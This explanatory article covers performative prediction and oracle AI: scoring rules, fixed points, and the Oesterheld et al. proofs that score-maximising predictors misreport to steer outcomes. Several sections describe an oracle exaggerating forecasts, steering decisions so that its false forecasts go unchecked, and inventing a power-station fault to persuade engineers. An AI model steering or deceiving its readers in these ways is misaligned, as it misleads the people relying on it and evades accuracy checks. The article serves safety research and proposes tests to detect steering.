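# Predictors that simulate the consequences of their own announcements

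## What is a predictor that simulates its own announcements?

A *searching predictor* is a system that simulates how people would respond to each announcement it could make, checks how well each announcement would match the events that followed, and publishes the one that matches best. This is one way to try to allow for the fact that some predictions change what they predict. For example, if a newspaper writes that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. If a navigation service shows that a side road is empty, several thousand drivers may turn onto it and fill it.

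Much of the interest in such systems comes from AI safety, where researchers have proposed *oracles* as a safer design than systems that act. Oracles are AI systems that answer questions and make forecasts but pursue no goals of their own in the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the standard ways of rewarding honest forecasts assume that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. This assumption is false for an oracle with many readers.

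The phenomenon is much older than AI. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that provokes the behaviour that makes it true. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical study, recounts the best-known experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. They gave the children of an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could pick out pupils who were about to "bloom". They then gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the children, which they had drawn at random. Eight months later, those children had on average gained more IQ points than their classmates.

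A forecast can also come true because of how people measure the outcome. The same study discusses software that marks a district as a crime hotspot. Police then patrol the district and record more crime there, so a forecaster graded on recorded crime would be scored as correct even if crime had not increased.

### Announcements, outcomes and scores

A system's *announcement* (or report), p, is the prediction it publishes. The *outcome map*, f, assigns to each announcement the probabilities of the possible outcomes after publication. If nobody reads the announcement or responds to it, f has the same value for every p. Otherwise, the probabilities depend on the announcement.

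An announcement with f(p) = p is a *fixed point*, meaning that it is accurate after the forecaster has made it. People also call fixed points self-fulfilling prophecies. Merton had false beliefs in mind, but a forecaster may also reach a fixed point by correctly accounting for the forecast's effects. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader who sees "30%" learns very little about the actual danger if p and f(p) can be far apart.

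To reward accuracy, a forecaster's employer needs a *scoring rule*, a formula S(p, i) that gives a number of points for having announced the probabilities p when outcome i happens. Write S(p, q) for the average score when the true probabilities are q. The rule is *proper* if announcing the truth is always at least as good as announcing anything else:

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q

It is strictly proper if the truth beats every other announcement outright. Two strictly proper rules come up constantly. The logarithmic score is

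S(p, i) = log pᵢ

the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Developers train large language models on this quantity with the sign reversed, under the name cross-entropy loss. The quadratic score is

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

which ranks forecasts exactly as the better-known Brier score does. For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who announces p when the truth is q loses 2(p − q)² points on average compared with telling the truth. If the true chance is 30%, announcing 30% earns 0.58 on average and announcing 50% earns 0.50.

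That calculation holds q still while p varies. Once people react to the announcement, q becomes f(p), and moving p moves both.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those are the fixed points. If the newspaper announces any of the three, the probability of a run will match the announcement. Any other announcement will be somewhat wrong. Announcing 30% produces a run with probability 24.6%, and announcing 80% produces one with probability 82.1%. The formula is a toy, but real cases may also have several fixed points. Honesty alone then doesn't determine which one to print, even though a calm forecast and an alarming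 one leave the depositors in very different positions.

### Three ways to arrive at an announcement

The simplest approach is to forecast as if nobody will read the forecast.

```
q = probability of the event if the forecaster stays silent
publish q
```

How badly this goes depends on how readers respond. Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models two kinds of response. In "drift", the true probability moves part of the way towards the announced one. A forecaster who announces the silent probability is then accurate, because the announcement leaves the true probability unchanged. In "reversion", a confident forecast undermines itself, as when supporters stay at home because they were told their candidate is nearly certain to win. Chan's formula for reversion mixes the silent probability with an even chance. The weight on the even chance is 4(p − 0.5)², where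 p is the announced probability, so it grows as the announcement approaches 0 or 1. Suppose a candidate would win with probability 90% if no forecast appeared. If the forecaster announces 90%, the weight on the even chance is 0.64, and the candidate's real chance drops to about 64%.

A forecaster can instead learn from what happens after publication.

```
p = any starting forecast
repeat:
    publish p
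    observe how often the event follows
    p = that frequency
```

This is ordinary retraining. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe it as the usual remedy whenever a model's data shift. It needs no theory of how readers behave, but it requires many similar occasions, and the forecaster makes its early mistakes in public. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts at 30% moves to about 25%, then 20%, then 15%, approaching the fixed point at 10%. A different starting forecast can lead to a different result.

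The searching predictor does its experimenting in private.

```
for each candidate announcement p:
    q = simulate the world in which p has appeared
    value[p] = S(p, q)
publish the p with the highest value
```

The simulator in the second line is a *world model*, a learned model of how things will go, which here must include the readers. If the simulator is good, q is close to f(p). This requires the forecaster to know the outcome map over the whole range of candidates, including announcements that nobody has ever made. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that anyone who knows the map well enough to write an efficient simulation can train a model against that simulation for as many rounds as they like without interacting with the real world.

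The search differs from retraining in its last line, where the system compares announcements by the score each would earn in the world it would bring about. Simulation alone does not make a searching predictor, because one can also run the retraining loop inside a simulator, feeding each simulated frequency back in as the next forecast.

### Two meanings of "best"

The difference between retraining and searching corresponds to two definitions of the best announcement. A *stable report* p* scores at least as well as any alternative when one holds its own consequences fixed:

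p* maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all p

A *score-maximising report* scores best when the consequences change along with the announcement:

p maximises S(p, f(p))

The literature calls these two kinds of report performatively stable and performatively optimal. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a report is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. If the probabilities are held fixed at f(p*), the best announcement is f(p*), so p* can be best only if it equals f(p*). All three fixed points in the bank example are therefore stable. A score-maximising report need not be a fixed point.

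Retraining repeatedly fits the forecast to the outcomes that the last forecast produced, to reach a stable report, which further retraining would leave unchanged. Searching compares possible reports to find the one that would score highest once published. Forecasting as if no one will read the report is not designed to find either report, because it ignores how publication changes the outcomes.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the improvement from a change of forecast into learning, which is fitting the current world better, and steering, which is moving the world to a place where forecasts score better. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper has been announcing 30%, so that runs happen with probability 24.6%, and it considers switching to 20%. If the probability of a run stayed at 24.6%, the switch would raise the average quadratic score only from 0.623 to 0.625. But the lower number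 also calms the depositors, which reduces the probability of a run to 15.8% and raises the score to 0.730. Nearly all of the gain comes from steering. A newspaper that searches over possible announcements takes that part of the gain into account when it picks its next number, while one that refits its forecast to past data does not.

An outsider can also more easily confirm that a report is stable than that it maximises the score. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that confirming stability requires only the data that the report produced. An outsider would need to know what would have happened under every other announcement to confirm that a report maximises the score.

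### Can a correct public prediction exist?

Long before software made predictions, economists asked whether a published forecast could be right. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that in economics it could not, because an authoritative forecast would cause people to act in ways that made it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Herbert Simon replied in separate papers in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied prices, while Simon's paper studied bandwagon and underdog effects in election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones, which can alter events, and asked when a public prediction could still come true.

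They showed that some prediction will match the outcome it produces if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the prediction. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability a drawing is enough. In a square with the announcement p along the bottom and the resulting probability f(p) up the side, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The curve of f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no probability exceeds 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point. With more than two outcomes, the square becomes a higher-dimensional shape, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point there too. If f also brings any two announcements closer together by at least some constant factor,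 there is exactly one fixed point.

In Chan's election, the candidate has a 90% chance of winning if the forecaster publishes nothing, and the reversion formula has a fixed point near 78%. If the forecaster publishes 78%, enough supporters are worried into voting and enough others are reassured into staying home that the candidate's actual chance becomes 78%.

The argument fails where f jumps. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank whenever the newspaper puts the chance of a run at 50% or more. The chance of a run is 20% with a rescue and 80% without one. Any announcement below 50% is then too low, and any announcement of 50% or more is too high. The graph of f jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no honest announcement exists. Simon's electorate has a similar problem, since votes come in whole numbers and a vote share moves in steps. The problem is less severe when the forecaster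 uses probabilities. If a forecaster isn't sure exactly which announced number will make each voter change course, the forecaster's beliefs vary smoothly with the announcement.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In the regulator's case, the newspaper could toss a coin and print either 49.9% or 50%. Half the time a run is 80% likely and half the time 20%, so over many occasions runs follow about half of the forecasts. A reader who cannot tell 49.9% from 50% will see the forecasts as accurate. Perdomo proves that a version of this always works and, unlike the 1954 papers, gives a way to find such a predictor. The forecaster first publishes for n rounds, using an algorithm that keeps its forecasts in line with outcomes even against an adversary. After that, it makes each forecast with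 one of its n past prediction rules, picked at random each time. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Perdomo is unenthusiastic about the benefits of this approach. The resulting predictors are stable, but a stable predictor can match outcomes perfectly while explaining none of their variation. For example, if announcing a probability p always makes the event's true probability p, so that f(p) = p, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly accurate but useless. Announcing 100% would be just as accurate and would leave no doubt about the outcome.

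Others have questioned how much the 1954 theorem establishes, since it shows that a correct prediction exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that finding it requires knowing the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct prediction. In Palacio-Vera's model, the difficulty depends on who the readers are. When everyone does what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, the obstacle is credibility, because a forecaster whom people fully believe can make a correct public prediction even if no correct private one is available. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of general exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist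 even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

### The tool AI debate of 2012

The idea of a forecaster that runs through its possible announcements by machine took shape in an argument on the web forum LessWrong, and none of these economists had imagined it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a criticism of a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained, among other things, that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the calculation and leaves the user to decide. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, and there is no reason to expect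 it to trick anybody.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He quoted Karnofsky's pseudocode for the tool, a loop that predicts the outcome of each possible action, computes its value, and reports the best action at the end. Yudkowsky objected to the reporting step, arguing that a system that explains its plans well must model the user and "select from among possible explanation-actions", so it chooses the explanation, too, for its effects. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the system replies that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and ends the disease at no cost.

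Karnofsky's loop goes through routes the user might take, while the search that worried Yudkowsky goes through things the machine might tell the user. I think their positions on this point are logically compatible, because a program can contain the loop without the search.

Predictions become harder to separate from their effects as the number of users grows. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a crowd driving home from a concert. If most drivers take the road that a route planner recommends, it stops being the fastest. To predict the travel time correctly, the planner has to take its own recommendation into account.

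Commenters on the forum described how an oracle could simulate its own announcements. It would first predict the future on the assumption that it will print some default message, and draft a report. It would then predict the future in which people read that draft, revise the report, and repeat until the report stopped changing. This is the retraining loop run inside a simulator, and the report may never stop changing. For example, people might drop their precautions and perish if told that humanity will survive the century, but take precautions and live if told that it won't. One commenter therefore suggested that the oracle search its possible reports for one that would come true once printed, and noticed that a system built only to predict would then favour some futures over others. Another participant denied that this was a preference, since the oracle was only discarding reports that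 would have turned out false. That defence is reasonable if the search stops at the first consistent report, but it doesn't apply if the oracle gives every candidate an expected score and publishes the highest, because the scores rank the futures as well as the reports.

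## What does searching over announcements reward?

The score that a searching predictor gives a candidate announcement depends on how close the announcement is to the truth and how predictable the announcement makes the outcome. A forecaster that cannot influence events can raise its score only by becoming more accurate, but a searching predictor can also make the outcome more predictable, and it often scores best by giving up some accuracy to do so.

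### Splitting the score in two

Suppose a forecaster announces p and the true probabilities are q. Write G(q) for the average score of a forecaster who announces q itself, so that G(q) = S(q, q). Under a proper score, this is the best average anyone can get when the truth is q. Write D(q, p) for what a forecaster loses by announcing p instead:

D(q, p) = S(q, q) − S(p, q)

Rearranging gives S(p, q) = G(q) − D(q, p). When readers respond to the announcement, q is f(p), so

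expected score of announcing p = G(f(p)) − D(f(p), p)

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call D the divergence and −G the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, the two parts are

G(q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q) and D(q, p) = 2(p − q)²

G is 0.50 when the event has a 50% chance of happening, 0.52 at 60%, 0.82 at 90%, and 1 when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. Under the logarithmic score, G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), which rises from −0.69 at 50% to 0 when the outcome is certain.

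If nobody reads the forecast, G is constant and the forecaster can only reduce D. Retraining also reduces only D, because it treats past outcomes as fixed. A search compares the whole expression across candidate announcements, so an announcement can score higher by raising G.

No strictly proper score avoids this. For a fixed announcement p, the average score S(p, q) is a straight line in q, because it is the two possible payoffs weighted by q and 1 − q. An honest forecaster's average score, G(q), is the highest of these lines at each q, so G is convex and reaches its maximum at q = 0 or q = 1. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) concludes from this that a forecaster with influence gains by making the distribution of outcomes more extreme.

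Some scores favour one extreme over the other. One example is the Brier score, −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, plus a bonus of one point whenever the event happens. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still maximises the expected score for events that the forecaster can't affect. But G(q) becomes q², which is 0 for an event that certainly won't happen and 1 for an event that certainly will. A searching predictor with this score would therefore favour announcements that make the event more likely. The ordinary quadratic and logarithmic scores treat the two outcomes alike, so searching with them favours certainty in either direction.

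### Why the honest announcement loses

Suppose readers respond to a forecast so that

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6)

This is Chan's drift with a silent probability of 60%. Each extra percentage point in the announcement adds 0.3 points to the true probability. The only fixed point is 60%.

A forecaster who announces 60% earns 0.68 under the quadratic score if the event happens and 0.28 if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore has a stake of 0.40 points in the event. Let x be the amount by which the announcement exceeds 0.6. The two parts of the score are then

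G = 0.52 + 0.12x + 0.18x²

D = 0.98x²

For small x, the gain from changing the event's probability is roughly proportional to x, while the penalty for misreporting is proportional to x², which is much smaller. A small enough exaggeration therefore raises the expected score. That score is 0.52 + 0.12x − 0.80x², which peaks at x = 0.12/1.60 = 0.075. The score-maximising report is 67.5%, and the true probability becomes 62.25%.

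A forecaster who ignored the readers would have announced 60% and been right. The one that simulates them makes an announcement that is wrong by 5.25 points, as its own simulation predicts, because this raises its average score slightly, from 0.5200 to 0.5245. A small error in the simulator could change which announcement scores highest, but a search that relies on its simulator will take any gain, however small.

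Oesterheld and colleagues derive a general condition by setting the slope of the expected score to zero. For a yes-or-no event, a score-maximising report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

Here f′(p) is how strongly the outcome responds to the announcement, G′(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event, and G″(p) is how sharply the score penalizes misreporting. Under the quadratic score, G′/G″ is p − 0.5. In the example, the error is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, as found above. Under the logarithmic score, G′/G″ is p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), and the condition must be solved numerically.

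The next table keeps the honest forecast at 60% and changes only the slope, which is how far the true probability moves when the announcement moves by one percentage point.

| Slope of f | Quadratic score: announced | True probability | Logarithmic score: announced | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 61.2% | 60.1% |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 66.6% | 62.0% |
| 0.4 | 80.0% | 68.0% | 73.1% | 65.2% |
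| 0.6 | 100% | 84.0% | 89.8% | 77.9% |

At slope 0.6, the expected quadratic score is 0.52 − 0.24x + 0.40x², which has no peak between 0 and 1. The forecaster does best by announcing that the event is certain, which earns an expected score of 0.68, although the event then happens only 84% of the time. The logarithmic score never rewards this false claim of certainty, because a forecaster who announces 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, but it still rewards overstating the probability by 12 percentage points.

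In the bank-run example, the three honest announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% earn 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82 under the quadratic score. A probable run is worth exactly as much as a probable calm, so if the newspaper considered only honest announcements, it would have a tie. But the search also considers dishonest ones. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes

f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946

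If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, G is 0.898 and D is 0.006, for a score of 0.892. Its best calm announcement is about 3%, which leads to a run with a probability of about 8% and scores 0.844. The newspaper therefore announces a certain run, because an alarming announcement can raise the chance of a run to 94.6%, while no announcement in this model can reduce it much below 8%. Under the logarithmic score, it announces 97.3%, and the run happens with probability 93.7%.

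The search selected the bank run because of a small asymmetry in how depositors respond. The calculation does not include the depositors' losses. With a slightly different response curve, the same newspaper would have calmed everyone.

### How general is the problem?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score guarantees that an honest announcement scores best, even when readers dampen the forecast's influence and there is only one honest announcement. The proof of their Proposition 1 begins with a world in which every announcement comes true, so that f(p) = p. Since G curves upwards, some announcement p′ scores higher than the desired announcement p*. Pulling every outcome slightly towards p* makes p* the only fixed point. But if the pull is small enough, the score of p′ barely changes, so p′ still scores higher than p* although it is no longer honest.

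Their Theorem 2 applies when the outcome map is drawn at random from a family of smooth functions whose values and slopes are spread over a continuous range. With probability 1, no announcement that gives every outcome some chance is both honest and score-maximising. For a yes-or-no event, the condition above shows why. If p = f(p), the left side is zero, so either f′(p) or G′(p) must be zero. Either would be a coincidence, because the first requires readers to be unresponsive at exactly that announcement, and the second requires the forecaster to have no stake in the event, which under a symmetric score happens only at 50%.

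The theorem doesn't cover forecasts that nobody responds to, because a completely flat outcome map has probability zero in such a family. Flat maps are common in practice. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't change the weather. The theorem also leaves out announcements of certainty. If announcing 100% makes an event certain, that announcement is both honest and the best available.

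Theorems 3 and 4 limit the size of the errors. Let L be the most the true probability can move per unit change in the announcement. The distance between a score-maximising report and the truth is at most L times the size of the forecaster's stake, divided by how sharply the score penalises misreporting. For a yes-or-no event, this limit is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. If L is below 1, so that there is a single fixed point, the distance from the report to that fixed point is at most the same limit divided by 1 − L.

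For slopes up to one half, the worst case reaches these limits. If the slope is 0.3 and the honest forecast is 78.6%, the best report under the quadratic score is 100%. The event then happens 85% of the time, so the error is 15 points, exactly L/2. The earlier example had the same slope but an error of 5.25 points, because an honest forecast of 60% gives the forecaster less to gain from changing the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues also construct scores that make the error arbitrarily small for yes-or-no events, but they prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

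To test more outcomes, the researchers simulated forecasts over five. Each simulated world was a random five-by-five table. Each column listed the probabilities that would follow if the forecaster declared one of the outcomes certain, and mixed forecasts produced mixtures of the columns. The researchers generated 1,000 worlds, discarded 52 in which the computation took more than two minutes, and found the best report under the quadratic score in the remaining 948. On average, the straight-line distance between that report and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the worlds had errors above 0.138. The average distance from the honest announcement was larger, at 0.152, because the announcement also changes the true probabilities.

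The error correlated more with the lopsidedness of the honest forecast (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (only 0.31). This agrees with the theory, since a forecaster whose honest forecast is nearly uniform has little stake in any particular outcome. The simulation used random tables, which don't model any real audience, so it is better evidence that the errors are common than that they would be this size.

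When several honest announcements exist, the predictor has to choose among them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a score-maximiser restricted to fixed points never picks one that lies between others, again because G curves upwards. The newspaper would never choose 60%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. An announcement of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true. Their quadratic scores are 0.82, 0.68 and 0.82, so maximising the score rules out 80% but doesn't decide between 10%, where the startup will probably fail, and 90%, where it will probably succeed. Heitzig objects that using any rule to pick one of them means making a decision about the founder's life on grounds that weren't in her question.

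### Steering without a visible error

In the examples so far, people can detect steering because the event happens less often than the forecaster said. Anyone who kept records would eventually notice that events announced at 67.5% happen 62% of the time. When a forecast helps someone choose between actions, steering may not produce this mismatch.

Hudson retells an example by Othman and Sandholm. A manager can take one of two actions, whose true chances of success are 50% and 25%. The manager asks a forecaster for the chance of success under each and takes the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the manager takes the first action, and the forecaster's average logarithmic score is log 0.5 = −0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action has a 20% chance and honestly reports 25% for the second, the manager takes the second. The forecaster then scores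 −0.56 on average, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss.

The manager has lost half the chance of success. Yet every forecast anyone can check is accurate, because the false one concerned an action nobody took. In the decomposition, D is zero on the action taken, and the whole gain comes from G. Boeken and colleagues give a traffic example of the same effect. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster may announce a terrible jam there so that all the drivers take Route B, which is more predictable. The forecast for Route B is correct, and no one is on Route A to see that it was clear.

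A forecaster's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it isn't steering. One would also need to check its forecasts about the options people rejected, for example by occasionally taking a rejected option at random.

### What sets the strength of the pressure?

The calculations above assume that the system finds the best announcement, but real systems try only a limited number. A simple system draws n candidate announcements from an ordinary model, scores each one in simulation and publishes the one with the highest score. Engineers already use this procedure, called best-of-n sampling, with language models, usually scoring outputs for helpfulness or correctness.

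Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, measure how far this selection moves a model's output from what it would have produced unaided. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if selection changes nothing and grows as it makes formerly rare outputs common. They prove that it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value. It gives 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase in candidates adds a little over two units. With n candidates, the winner beats a single ordinary draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 91% for ten candidates, and searching a thousand raises it by only nine percentage points.

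For steering, a more useful measure may be how much a search can raise the chance of one particular announcement. The system can publish an announcement only if it is among the n draws, so selection multiplies its probability by at most n. If the underlying model would write a manipulative message once in a million attempts, a search over a thousand candidates would publish it in at most one in a thousand searches. A search over a million could publish it most of the time, if it scores higher than everything else. The danger of a search therefore depends on both what the model tends to propose and how many proposals the system examines. This limit holds when the system only draws and selects candidates, but a program that improves them step by step can reach announcements that the original model would almost never write.

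The number of possible answers also matters. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. However many times the system draws, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, because the most that selection can do is pick the better output every time. A forecast in whole percentages has 101 possible values, so the forecaster can choose among at most 101 futures, and even a short search covers them. In the example with slope 0.6, ten candidates drawn uniformly between 0 and 100% include one of at least 90% about two thirds of the time, and the search selects the highest. A message of a hundred words from a vocabulary of a thousand has 10³⁰⁰ possible values. Nearly all of these are nonsense, and many of the rest would affect readers in the same way, but they still allow a far wider range of futures than a percentage does.

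Finally, the readers have to act on the answer. If they ignore it, the slope of f is zero and there is nothing to gain from steering. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) uses a toy model in which a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. If the company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicts 6, investors and customers respond and it earns 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would come true.

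The prediction's large influence on profit doesn't by itself give the oracle a reason to steer. Suppose the oracle minimises its average squared error, which equals the squared gap between the prediction and the average profit, plus the variance of the profit. In this toy model, the prediction changes the average profit but not its variance, so the search settles on the accurate prediction. If larger profits were also more erratic, the oracle would reduce its error by predicting too little and keeping the company small. Influence is dangerous under an accuracy score when the announcement can change how uncertain the graded quantity is.

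### Are the most predictable worlds disastrous?

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a predictor searching over announcements might favour catastrophe if it aimed for predictability. They reason that life is fairly chaotic, and "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one", as Hudson writes elsewhere, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a malign superintelligence.

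The decomposition supports the first step of this argument, since a searching predictor gains from predictability. But G measures only the predictability of the quantity in the question. A newspaper that forecasts whether one bank will fail gains nothing if the rest of the world becomes orderly. It gains when the bank is nearly certain to fail or nearly certain to survive, and it gains equally from either. For most questions, at least one of the two answers is harmless.

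The claim becomes more plausible as the question becomes broader. On a single yes-or-no question with an honest forecast of 60%, perfect certainty would improve the logarithmic score by 0.67 points. Perfect certainty about a thousand independent events, each as uncertain as a coin toss, would improve it by about 693 points. A calming or alarming announcement about one bank would not achieve that. An oracle that forecasts many people's behaviour in detail would gain from anything that made people behave more uniformly, including killing or controlling them.

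Even then, the oracle can only choose among the futures that its possible announcements would produce. Suppose it forecasts a city's electricity use for every hour of the next month. The most predictable outcome is that the city uses no electricity. If the oracle may publish only numbers, a forecast of zero won't bring this about, because the engineers will assume that the program has broken. A forecast of a shortage might cause the city to ration electricity, which would flatten the daily peaks and make the remaining hours easier to forecast. Rationing would be unwelcome, but far less harmful than the destruction of the city.

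If the oracle also writes a report to accompany the numbers, it can bring about much worse futures. It could use the report to recommend a rationing scheme, invent a fault in the power station or persuade an engineer to shut the station down. If the grader checks only the numbers, the oracle isn't penalized for false statements in the report. It can choose whatever text makes electricity use most predictable, and then forecast the result honestly. It would have an excellent record, as the forecaster did with the two actions.

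If the grader instead judges whether the text itself came true, the oracle can also raise its score through its choice of wording. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to become true may choose a phrasing that makes the answer self-fulfilling. Such an oracle may also find it easier to score well by being vague, since "electricity use will vary" is nearly certain to be true without any change in the world. That vagueness makes the oracle useless, though not necessarily dangerous. Applying a proper scoring rule to a full set of probabilities removes the incentive to be vague, because a vague forecast then scores lower than a precise and correct one.

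The argument also holds only if the oracle expects its attempt to succeed. The search ranks announcements by their average score, which includes the futures in which the attempt fails. Someone who discovers that the oracle has lied about the power station may switch the oracle off, or start an investigation whose effects are hard to foresee. A half-successful attempt to seize control would probably make a city less predictable. A searching predictor with modest abilities should therefore prefer small, reliable gains, such as those from slightly exaggerating a probability or recommending something that favours routine. This protection weakens as the predictor gets better at simulation and persuasion, because it would have more plans that it could expect to work.

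The argument shows that an accuracy score doesn't protect against disaster and that a disaster could sometimes score best, but not that disaster is the usual result. When the prediction is a single percentage about a narrow question, the expected harm is a distorted forecast and a push towards one of two outcomes, which can still be serious if one of them is a bank run. A catastrophe would require a broad question, expressive answers, trusting readers and a search strong enough to find a plan that would work.

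Steering should first appear in much duller forms, which researchers could look for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes telling a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that steers towards predictability should name simple experiments, whose results are easy to foresee. The researchers would then repeat the question after telling the model that people will ignore its answer. If the model names simple experiments only because people often run them, the bias should be the same under both instructions.

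## What happens when planners search inside a learned model?

In the calculations so far, the searching predictor had an accurate simulator. A real predictor would have to learn its simulator from data, and some of what it learned would be wrong. Engineers have built many systems that search inside a learned simulator, mostly for robots and games, and have measured how the simulator's mistakes affect the search.

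### One step of a robot's plan

In *model-based planning*, a system tests actions in a world model before taking one. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a typical version for a robot arm. Researchers trained a world model on about 62 hours of video of an arm at a table. Given the current camera image and a movement, the model predicts a compressed version of the next image. A person then supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place, and the system repeatedly uses the model to choose movements toward that goal.

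```
repeat:
    start with a broad range of possible movements
    10 times:
        draw 800 movements from the range
        predict the image that each would lead to
        narrow the range around the movements that end nearest the goal
    make the movement in the middle of the range
    look at the new camera image
```

The narrowing procedure, called the cross-entropy method, took 16 seconds to choose each movement. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials when it was given pictures of two intermediate steps. A system that imitated human operators succeeded in 15%.

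The parts of this loop correspond to parts of the searching predictor.

| Step | Robot arm | Searching predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Movements | Announcements |
| Simulate | The next camera image | Events after publication |
| Score | Closeness to the goal image | Accuracy of the announcement |
| Act | Move | Publish |
| Correct | Look and plan again | Publish a revised forecast, if there is still time |

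A robot arm's planner and a searching predictor differ most in how they score their options. A person chooses the arm's goal image, and the arm can succeed only by changing the world to match it. The predictor's score instead compares an announcement with the simulated outcome. Robot experiments can therefore show how well a search works with a faulty model, but they don't test whether a predictor would steer people.

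The arm can also correct a mistake before it does much harm, because it moves at most 13 centimetres between observations. A newspaper that forecasts a bank run can print a lower estimate the next day, but depositors will already have read the first one.

### Why the winning candidate disappoints

A search compares estimated values, and each estimate is a true value plus an error. Suppose every candidate is equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The winner is then the candidate with the largest error in its favour. On average, that error is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The simulator's estimates may therefore be right on average for every candidate and still be too high for the one the search picks. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

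If some candidates really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out how much, for AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the one with the best result. Let σ be the standard deviation of the estimates, h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Then, on average,

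winner's real lead over the average candidate = h²σκ

amount by which the estimate overstates it = (1 − h²)σκ

With 100 candidates and half the variance due to error, the winner looks 2.5σ better than average and is really 1.25σ better.

Under these assumptions, a longer search (a larger N) finds better candidates, but the disappointment also grows. A longer search can lead to a worse choice only if the errors follow a different pattern, for example if a few unusual candidates have very large errors. Learned simulators often have this pattern because they are most reliable near their training data and can be badly wrong elsewhere.

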